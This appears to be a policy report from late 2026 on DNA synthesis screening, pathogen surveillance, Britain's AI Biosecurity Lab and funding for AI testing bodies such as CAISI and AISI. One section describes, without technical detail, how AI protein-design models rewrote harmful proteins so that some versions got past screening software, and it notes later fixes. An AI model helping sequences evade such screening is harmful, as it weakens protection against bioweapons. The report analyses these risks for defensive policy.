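
| | 2024 framework | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | The same group |
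| How a supplier shows that it screens | Mostly its own declaration | It uses a screener that NIST has verified, and appears on a public list |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners, with screeners reporting directly to authorities such as the FBI |

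Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, they must also verify customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years, and HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, will maintain the list of approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages, and in full from October 2027. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

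Independent testing is probably the most useful part of the policy. Under the old framework, a university had no easy way to tell a supplier with good software from one that had merely signed a form. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders to see what gets through. Like published tests of AI models, this is a good use of public money because every buyer can rely on the results. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST had to do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether the money would arrive.

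Other experts in the same report welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could order short pieces from several suppliers, so that each saw only a harmless-looking part. The eight-year records could help investigators reconstruct such a purchase later, but suppliers would have to compare orders to stop it at the time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the machine rules cover only new synthesizers, and laboratories already have many older ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. She also said that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic sequence.

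The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens customers. A supplier that serves universities may decide to screen all its customers because running two systems is awkward, but one with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

### Bills, and rules in other countries

Congress could close that gap. NTI favours combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law that covers every supplier selling to American customers. ChinaTalk reports that the Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department and the White House science office to act on screening, and that the House bill is narrower. Neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress,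 which begins in January 2027, but supporters will have to reintroduce the bills then.

The proposal has unusually broad support. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's June open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). According to ChinaTalk, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. DNA suppliers do the screening, so it costs AI companies almost nothing, and their support is less impressive than the suppliers'. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed a law for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's challenges, meaning that established companies might shape the rules to suit themselves.

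Britain has screening guidance but no legal requirement. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, says officials had surveyed suppliers and users about how far they follow the guidance and planned to decide within a year whether to put it into law. That timetable may slip because Keir Starmer's government, which set it, has since left office. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would legally require suppliers to screen, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on the text.

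National screening rules don't stop buyers from ordering DNA from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and wants the US and China to discuss screening in their AI talks. Hopkins expects trade to achieve more than diplomacy. If foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to American customers, many might find it simplest to screen everyone. This would give large exporters a reason to screen, but not a small company that sells only at home.

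### Proteins that AI has rewritten

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and AI can weaken that method. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. People can therefore use protein design models to rewrite a sequence with the aim of preserving the protein's function. The software may not flag the new sequence if it differs too much from the original.

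Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations tested this on screening software and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Some of the redesigned sequences got past the software. The researchers privately warned the screening companies, which released fixes before the paper came out. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

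The study doesn't show that the missed designs were dangerous. Computer predictions that a redesigned protein will work are often wrong, and checking them requires laboratory tests. On the other hand, the researchers started from known harmful proteins, so the software had originals to compare the designs with. A protein designed from scratch would have no such original, so a better similarity search wouldn't help much.

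The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. IARPA, which ran the TrojAI programme on backdoors, began paying for this kind of software in 2017 through its Fun GCAT programme. Prediction is harder than comparison because biologists don't know the function of many natural genes, let alone invented ones. It also makes the rules harder to apply, because two experts may disagree about whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause harm, whereas a supplier can check a list the same way every time. This is partly why the missing guidance in October mattered so much.

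Whichever method suppliers use, each new generation of design models may expose new gaps. Hindustan Times argues that somebody must therefore fund regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. The 2025 repair went well because the researchers and companies cooperated voluntarily. NIST's new testing duty could make such repairs routine, if NIST gets the staff.

### Finding a disease that nobody is looking for

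Screening will miss some DNA orders, and many outbreaks don't involve ordered DNA, so the next chance to limit the damage is to notice an outbreak early. An ordinary laboratory test detects only the virus it was designed for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a throat swab. Software sorts the fragments by organism and flags any that are unfamiliar or becoming more common, so it could detect a new virus.

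Early detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubles every four days, a system that detects the outbreak at one tenth of the prevalence detects it earlier by

4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13.3 days.

Health officials would gain almost two weeks and would start with a tenth as many infected people to trace. The gain depends on how fast the disease spreads, and would be less than a week if infections doubled every two days. Each extra day spent transporting and analysing samples also reduces the gain by a day, so a slow, highly sensitive system may be no better than a faster, less sensitive one.

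Detecting a virus when few people are infected is expensive because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in 100 million belongs to the new virus when one person in 1,000 is infected, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 10 from the virus, perhaps enough to notice. When only one person in 10,000 is infected, the same laboratory will see about one, which could easily be an error. To see 10 again, it must read 10 billion fragments, so gaining those 13 days takes roughly ten times as much sequencing.

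Britain has built parts of a system to detect biological threats. By July 2026 the UK Health Security Agency could collect wastewater from 31 sites and analyse it using targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens. These tests are useful for finding polio or a known influenza strain, but would miss a truly new virus. The government plans to try wider monitoring of sewage from towns, hospitals and transport, along with air sampling in crowded places.

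Untargeted sequencing is further along in hospitals. Eighteen of a planned 30 National Health Service sites were setting it up for patients with severe respiratory infections. It gives a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospitals also send their data to a national platform, mSCAPE, which found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026. That is a good result for diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how soon the platform would detect a new epidemic.

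Hospitals detect outbreaks late. Suppose one infected person in 100 needs hospital treatment, ten days after infection. The first such patient will typically be among the first 100 people infected. If infections double every four days, about 570 people will have been infected by the time that patient arrives. If only one in ten of these patients goes to a hospital that sequences samples, it may take ten patients, and another 13 days, to find the virus. Sewage also carries traces from people with mild symptoms who never see a doctor, but only if the virus passes into sewage. The two methods therefore complement each other, and hospital sequencing also helps the patient being tested.

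Governments can also test air travellers, since a new disease often arrives from abroad. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at American airports since 2021, and has also tested wastewater from aircraft. It has used these samples mainly to look for known viruses and their new variants. The British government plans to pilot metagenomic sequencing at the border on imported meat ingredients for raw pet food, but says only that it may consider genetic monitoring of arriving people.

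Britain's Integrated Security Fund paid for the wastewater work and allocated £15 million to innovation across biological security in the year to July. That can pay for trials at a few dozen sites. Permanent monitoring needs money every year, even when it finds nothing, which is when a finance ministry will be most tempted to cut it.

### Was it engineered?

Once doctors find a new pathogen, a government will want to know whether somebody made it. Engineering can leave traces in the genome, such as genes from unrelated organisms side by side, or short sequences from laboratory tools. In 2018, IARPA started a programme called FELIX to develop software and laboratory tests to detect these traces. Investigators could use them to learn that an organism had been altered, but not necessarily who had done it or why, because many legitimate laboratories use the same engineering tools.

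Britain's defence laboratory leads a similar effort. It has commissioned £1.5 million of research, which the UK government reports has improved its ability to tell whether an organism grew in a laboratory. It also worked with Canada to complete a first computer exercise in detecting engineered genomes. The participating laboratories expect to declare a basic working capability in 2027.

AI could make this work harder by designing genomes without the usual traces. Homeland Security News Wire's *Biothreats & Biosecurity* reports a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, that AI might produce agents that escape current methods of attribution, though the commission thinks AI can help investigators too. The same digest mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline. A buyer would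 want an independent test of that claim on genomes the company hadn't seen.

This work is mostly useful for deterrence and investigation. A patient needs the same care whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and doctors shouldn't wait to learn its origin before they isolate cases.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's £100 million for AIBL is the biggest new public commitment to using AI for biological defence. AIBL will first work to improve early detection of new biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. These first tasks don't include checking DNA orders, and AISI remains responsible for testing frontier models.

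AIBL will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. The Cabinet Office hopes philanthropists will add to its funding. It will work with the health security, animal health and defence laboratories, which have the samples, secure facilities and legal duties that a new organisation lacks. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for drugs and vaccines designed by AI. Independence may let AIBL hire faster and pay more than a government department. It also means that AIBL can't order a hospital to share data or a laboratory to change its methods, so it will depend on these partners to adopt its tools.

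So far AIBL is mostly a plan. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement named no director, site or start date, and didn't give the period over which the £100 million would be spent. The money would come to £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten.

The government announced a separate £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*). AI can shorten the early part of that work by proposing vaccine designs. People still have to make the vaccine, test it on animals and volunteers, and manufacture millions of doses, which takes most of the time and money.

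### Does it matter whose models the lab uses?

The companies' in-kind support could be worth twice the government's cash. If AIBL came to rely on that much computing and the companies didn't renew their offers, buying it at their list prices would cost more than AIBL's whole public budget. A lab that gets computing free also has little reason to check whether a cheaper model would be good enough.

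Access could also end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's customers under the American export control order of June 2026. A British laboratory would have been among the foreign users the order targeted. Losing a model for 19 days would usually be a nuisance, but in an epidemic that doubled every four days, infections would grow about 27-fold in that time.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one than AISI would have in the same position, because AIBL isn't supposed to judge its sponsors' models. But its researchers may learn that one of those models gives dangerous help, and they should be free to publish this or tell AISI without risking their credits. The people involved also know each other well. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025. These ties don't make the arrangement improper, but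 they are a good reason to publish its terms.

The case for accepting the credits is still fairly strong. The most capable models are the ones most likely to help with difficult biology, and no public body can build its own for £100 million. The companies' filters also block much of this work for ordinary customers, so the lab needs their permission as well as their computers. Much of what AIBL will need doesn't come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Early detection depends on samples, sequencing machines and agreements to share data. Vaccine design relies heavily on specialised biology models, some of which Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research may provide.

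AIBL can limit the danger by building tools that work with more than one supplier's model and by keeping control of its data and test results. It could also keep an open-weight model ready on British computers as a backup. This model would probably be several months behind the best closed models, but nobody abroad could switch it off. The lab would have to test the backup regularly on real tasks to find any failures before an outbreak.

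## How much is being spent, and what would adequate protection cost?

Governments have published more than a dozen sums for AI security, including AIBL's £100 million. Adding them up would mean little, because some cover one year and others four, and many are still promises. The table gives the period and status of each. American fiscal years start on 1 October and are named after the year in which they end. "Allocated" means the British government has assigned the money to a department in its multi-year plans, though Parliament still approves spending each year.

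| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Model testing | Appropriated |
| CAISI, agency's request | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Model testing | Proposed |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Model testing | Proposed authorisation |
| CISA (US) | At least $5 million | Fiscal 2027 | AI-enabled security tests of civilian agencies | Proposed by Senate appropriators |
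| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (US) | $29.5 million | Two years to August 2025 | Prizes for finding and fixing flaws | Spent |
| AISI (UK) | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Model testing and research | Allocated |
| AISI, extra money | £120 million | None given | Model testing and research | Announced October 2026 |
| AIBL (UK) | £100 million | None given | Biological defence | Announced October 2026 |
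| Biological surveillance and countermeasures (UK) | £65 million | None given | Defence against priority pathogens | Announced October 2026 |
| National Cyber Shield (UK) | £60 million | First phase | AI agents for cyber defence | Announced October 2026 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (UK) | £70 million | None given | Finding exposed systems | Announced October 2026 |
| National Agentic Security Unit (UK) | £40 million | None given | Investigating rogue AI agents | Announced October 2026 |
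| AI Office (EU) | About €9 million | Call of 2025 | Tests and technical help | Put out to tender |
| AI safety institute's research programme (Canada) | About C$27 million | None given | AI safety research | Announced |
| AI and cybersecurity investment (Italy) | Up to €1 billion | None given | Venture capital for companies | Earmarked by a 2025 law |

The Canadian and Italian figures come from the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which surveys public and private funding in this field. Italy's sum is the largest in the table but probably the least relevant, because it buys stakes in companies rather than paying for open research. Germany approved an AI security institute in June 2026, and Japan has expanded the remit of its existing institute, but neither institute funds outside research so far.

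Some large American budgets are missing from the table because their published totals combine AI security with other spending. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That figure doesn't separate spending on protecting models from spending on the computers that run them. The cost of the NSA's classified hacking benchmark isn't public because the agency's budget is secret.

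### Six, eight or twelve times CAISI's budget?

Britain's science department, DSIT, confirmed £240 million for AISI in October 2025 in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The sum covers a spending review period of four financial years, an average of £60 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's annual average is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the same ratio.

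Some press accounts give six times instead. They most likely divided 60 by 10 without converting pounds into dollars, though a lower estimate of AISI's budget would produce the same answer. Comparing the headline figures, £240 million and $10 million, overstates the gap at 32 times even after conversion, because the British figure covers four years and the American figure covers one.

The extra £120 million raises the ratio, but the government hasn't said how many years the money covers. Spread over the same four years, it would bring AISI's average annual budget to £90 million, about twelve times CAISI's. If AISI spent it all in one year, its budget for that year would be 24 times CAISI's.

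Even if the ratio is correct, Britain may not test eight times as much, because AISI spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers. The American programme, as the Paris Peace Forum describes it, evaluates and defends but doesn't fund outside research. The NSA also does some of the American testing at its own expense. The funding gap is still large enough to matter, especially since CAISI got the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop, while the models it tests became far more capable.

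### How headline totals mislead

The British package of October 2026 is usually reported as about £600 million for AI security. The items in UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* add up to £621 million, of which only £415 million is for AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence. The rest includes items that don't protect anyone from a stolen model, such as £60 million to invest in British companies, £30 million for regional mayors and £18 million for a chip design academy.

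Budget lines can also overlap. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, as well as £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre combined. The £154 million may include the £130 million, leaving £24 million for other work, or the two amounts may be separate. A £25 million fund for AI and cybersecurity companies is part of the Cyber Shield's £60 million, so adding it to the total would count it twice.

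Model credits can also be mistaken for government spending. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* gives the investment in AIBL as £200 million, which is the value of the companies' credits, not the government's cash. The body of the article gives both figures correctly.

A one-time sum is also worth less to a testing body than the same amount spread over several years. It can pay for computers or a laboratory trial, but it can't fund permanent jobs because it runs out. It may also be slow to spend. Senate appropriators complain in their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of a large one-time fund almost a year after Congress passed it.

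The Paris Peace Forum estimates that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded safety and security research. This estimate is rough. It is based on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year and about $200 million of philanthropy, but $200 billion of investment would already make the ratio 1,000 to 1, so the true ratio could easily be more than twice as lopsided. The figure shows how small the independent part of the field is, but it is a poor measure of total spending on protection because it leaves out government budgets and what companies spend on their own security.

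### Proposals to give CAISI more

H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, would authorise $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in all. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said it was important that CAISI be "adequately funded", and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment that Obernolte withdrew. Support from both parties has not yet led to any extra money, and even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the funds.

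Obernolte based his $100 million figure on a judgement about CAISI's growing workload rather than a costed plan. He withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. His bill provides for a study that would recommend an amount to Congress, but the text (House Science Committee, 2026) sets requirements only "if the Secretary conducts the study", which seems to leave the choice to the Commerce Department. Congress would do better to require the study, since otherwise it would have to choose between $20 million and $100 million with little evidence for either.

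In August, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a broader set of proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI that automates AI research. Their recommendations cover seven areas, including technologies that help society withstand disruption and the government's capacity to understand and respond to such AI. They looked for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger they feared never arrived.

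CAISI does well on that test, because good testers would be useful for checking ordinary hacking ability even if AI never took over AI research. An SL5 data centre is harder to justify this way, because much of the expense is worthwhile only if a leading state makes stealing the model a top priority.

Some of the recommendations would cost the government little directly but would give it more work. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require more transparency from developers and describe several bills that would do so. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If nobody at Commerce has the time and skill to read the reports, companies will spend money writing them with very little benefit to the public.

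### The 2027 budget is still unsettled

The White House's 2027 budget request would nearly triple CAISI's funding while cutting that of its parent body, NIST, by more than half. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts NIST's current budget at $1.85 billion and the request at $854 million. CAISI might lose NIST colleagues it relies on for measurement and cybersecurity, and NIST also has to test DNA screening software under the November policy.

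The House committee's bill would give NIST $1.3 billion. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) calls this a cut of $160 million, but NIST's total budget would fall by $550 million. Most of that drop is in earmarks, money that members of Congress reserve for particular projects. The $160 million cut excludes earmarks, taking the budget from about $1.19 billion to $1.03 billion, and these figures are the better guide to what NIST itself could do.

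The Senate Appropriations Committee's version includes $1.1 billion for NIST. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives no separate amount for CAISI.

The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Senate appropriators would instead give the agency about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. That includes more than $60 million to hire staff for critical positions. The $5 million for AI-enabled security tests is about 0.2% of the total, so CISA's overall budget will matter far more to hospitals and water companies than the money for those tests.

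Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). At last year's rate, CAISI would have about $2 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year. The White House has already sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in another stopgap, as Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports, so the delay may well continue into the new year.

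The final figures could differ a lot from the request. Congress mostly ignored the administration's proposed 2026 cuts to science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. It could also ignore the requested increase for CAISI.

### What a testing budget buys

People are the main expense in testing. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including office and benefits, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for experiments. Running the models is cheap by comparison. AISI calculated that a full-length cyber range run on an earlier Claude model cost $85. At that rate, 200 runs would cost $17,000.

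Two biology laboratory trials a year would cost $3.8 million, based on the $1.9 million spent on the trial with 153 novices, leaving enough for about 25 specialists. With the $20 million in H.R. 9363, CAISI could run both trials and employ about 65 people. This rough calculation suggests that $20 million would support a respectable testing programme at present salaries, while $100 million makes sense only if CAISI takes on much more, such as outside research grants, regular tests of open-weight models and a large computing facility of its own.

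Higher salaries would quickly use up a budget increase. CAISI needs people who know machine learning and have practical security or laboratory experience, and the Paris Peace Forum reports that well-resourced laboratories draw them away with higher pay and better computing. If each specialist cost the government $500,000, the $20 million budget that also covers two trials would pay for only about 32.

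Kratsios wants a centre that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to industry. This would bring in current knowledge, which matters because testers' skills can go out of date in months. But someone who expects to work for OpenAI or Anthropic in two years may hesitate to write a damaging report about either. CAISI could reduce that problem by having permanent staff make the final judgement and barring temporary staff from testing a likely employer's models. Permanent staff need reliable yearly funding, which is another reason to prefer a modest annual increase to a large one-time grant.

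Money can also arrive too late. An American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that it takes about five months, at best, to go from inviting proposals to paying grants. By AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time. A testing body therefore needs some money it can spend immediately, without running a new grant competition for every question.

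### The price of SL4 and SL5

No organisation has reached SL5, so there is no firm figure for its cost. Anyone estimating it should state whether the figure covers only the building and its guards, or also special chips, staff vetting and the research a laboratory loses by working under stricter rules, because these costs differ enormously.

The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest internal clearance in each weight enclave at all times, or 17,520 working hours a year. At 1,800 hours per person, each enclave needs about ten people. At $250,000 each, these guards would cost $2.5 million a year, which is a quarter of CAISI's budget but very little for a frontier developer.

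Lost research time could cost much more. A hypothetical laboratory with $10 billion worth of chips that stay useful for four years would use up $2.5 billion of their value each year. If air gaps, restricted software and transfers on encrypted disks made its researchers 10% less productive, the loss would be equivalent to $250 million a year, or 100 times the cost of the guards. Changing that 10% by a few percentage points would affect the total more than any plausible error in the price of walls and doors. A government that wants a credible cost estimate should therefore probably help pay for the SL5 Task Force's planned prototype.

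SL4 should cost less to run than the higher level because its requirements are lighter, and much of the chip development would serve both. A company could therefore aim for SL4 first, and most of its spending would still be useful if it later decided to go further. The building, however, would be hard to upgrade.

### Who should pay for it?

A developer should generally pay for the guards and the building, which protect a product it sells. It should also bear the loss of research time, partly because lost time is harder to verify than spending. A government can inspect an invoice for a steel door, but it can't easily check a claim that security rules made researchers 10% slower, and a company that expected compensation would have an incentive to exaggerate.

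Chip security and the first prototype are better candidates for public money because every laboratory could use the results. The government could require that the designs be available to all developers, including smaller ones.

Developers could also pay for testing without choosing their own tester. Congress could charge every large developer a levy, whatever the test results. If the five companies that now have agreements with CAISI split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. A company couldn't stop paying after a bad report, which removes the worst danger of an ordinary fee. But the companies could still lobby Congress to lower the levy, and testers whose whole budget came from five firms might be reluctant to drive one out of the market. A mixture of a levy and general taxation would be safer than either alone.

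Philanthropy fills some of the gap. The Hewlett Foundation's new programme on emerging technology and security will spend $100 million over five years, an average of $20 million a year, which is twice CAISI's funding. The programme covers more than AI, but protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats is a priority. Private donors can move into neglected areas and pay competitive salaries, but their funding can also end suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months collapsed too, and researchers lost their support.

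### Why nobody can give the risk reduced per pound

According to the press release that confirmed AISI's £240 million, every £1 of government research spending brings £8 in net economic benefits. That average covers research as varied as cancer drugs and quantum computers, so it can't be applied to AISI. AISI's benefits are harder to measure than those of a new medical scanner, because economists can count sales and treated patients but not attacks that were prevented.

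A break-even calculation shows how much depends on guesswork. Take AISI's average budget of £60 million a year, and suppose that a serious AI-enabled attack would cost £100 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is £1 billion, and AISI pays for itself by reducing the risk by

60 million / (0.01 × 100 billion) = 6%.

If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only £10 million a year. Preventing that loss entirely would not, by itself, justify AISI's budget. Nobody has enough evidence to say which of these probabilities is more accurate.

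The size of the reduction is just as uncertain. A test prevents harm only if it leads a developer or government to act differently. When AISI finds a jailbreak and the company fixes it, AISI and the company share the credit, and some attackers will switch to another model. A carefully designed laboratory trial left the effect of AI on novices unclear, so the effect of a policy that limits their access to AI must be at least as unclear.

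Narrower metrics exist, such as FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker must spend to get past each company's safeguards. A government could compare programmes by how much they raise that cost for each pound spent. This would favour protections whose effects are easy to test, such as filters, over warnings and staff vetting, whose successes often stay secret. The comparison would also be misleading for open-weight models if it counted only the attacker's computing costs and omitted the work of assembling the text that the developer had filtered out of the training data.

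## Who is in charge, and do the agencies work together?

No single U.S. agency is in charge of acting on AI test results. Security agencies, civilian departments and several White House offices share the work, and the White House changed how it is divided more than once in 2026. This matters because a test result reduces risk only if it reaches an official who can act on it.

### Who does what in Washington

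| Body | Its part in AI security | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Hacking, biology, chemistry |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models are above the classified threshold; its AI Security Center writes guidance against theft | Hacking, theft |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Orders civilian agencies to patch flaws; offers tools to hospitals, utilities and local governments | Software flaws |
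| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the review of new models | Software flaws, hacking |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on the clearinghouse and the threshold; helps oversee the companies' safety accord | Mostly hacking |
| Energy Department | Supplies nuclear expertise; works with companies on the security of data centres | Nuclear weapons, theft |
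| Health Department | Helps keep the list of approved DNA suppliers; its disease control agency looks for outbreaks | Biology, but not AI models |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Coordinates policy until February 2027, unless the White House extends its work | All of these |

Most of the cyber entries come from the executive order of 2 June. According to Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, the order gave the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles. The Treasury already works with banks on cyber defence, which makes it a less surprising choice.

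Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design the review of frontier models, in consultation with Commerce and the White House. The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials. The Federal Register text lists nobody from Commerce among them, although Commerce's CAISI was already testing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work, and noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

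Three days after the order, President Trump issued a second directive, on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to 15 senior officials, including the energy secretary but not the secretaries of commerce or health. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI. This help may include joint testing.

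CAISI's absence from the address list alone proves little, since a security memorandum naturally goes to security officials. But *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the section on AI threats also omits CAISI. The new memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The older document had made CAISI's predecessor the developers' main contact for voluntary testing and divided classified testing by subject, with hacking assigned to the NSA and nuclear weapons to the Energy Department.

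The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force organises prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI and tries to stop different offices from unknowingly working on the same case. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Some overlap is useful because two agencies that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes. But a developer may have to give both CAISI, under its agreement, and the NSA, under the order, access to an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a model, the NSA would make the final decision on hacking under the order, which gives no one that authority on biology.

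### Who owns biological risk?

CAISI has the best claim to be in charge, but its assigned tasks give it no power over developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its present form in June 2025, those tasks included work on biosecurity and chemical misuse, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre was also to lead the government's unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security.

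If CAISI found that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it could tell the developer. The June order wouldn't help unless the model was also very good at hacking. The Health Department could press DNA suppliers to be careful, but the federal screening rules bind only buyers with federal research money. The White House could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic, but it would have to improvise again. The outcome would depend mainly on the developer.

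The Super Intelligence Force could settle the question. It adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. Biosecurity is one of the study's three subjects. The force's four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and a Pentagon undersecretary, none of whom runs a health agency. The force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, although the White House could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

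For now the administration relies on the companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord names biological and chemical threats among the dangers that need safeguards, but the companies build the safeguards and choose their own outside auditors. On 3 December, the companies and the task force agreed that each company would have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that a board committee at each company "will aim" to review compliance by the January date.

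These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't set a standard for the audit's quality. A company that can dismiss its auditor could also do so to avoid a bad report.

### CAISI's year

CAISI grew weaker during 2026, mostly because of White House decisions. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked for Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order.

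The week after the order was issued on 2 June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security, and the Wall Street Journal's sources saw the order as a win for both. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

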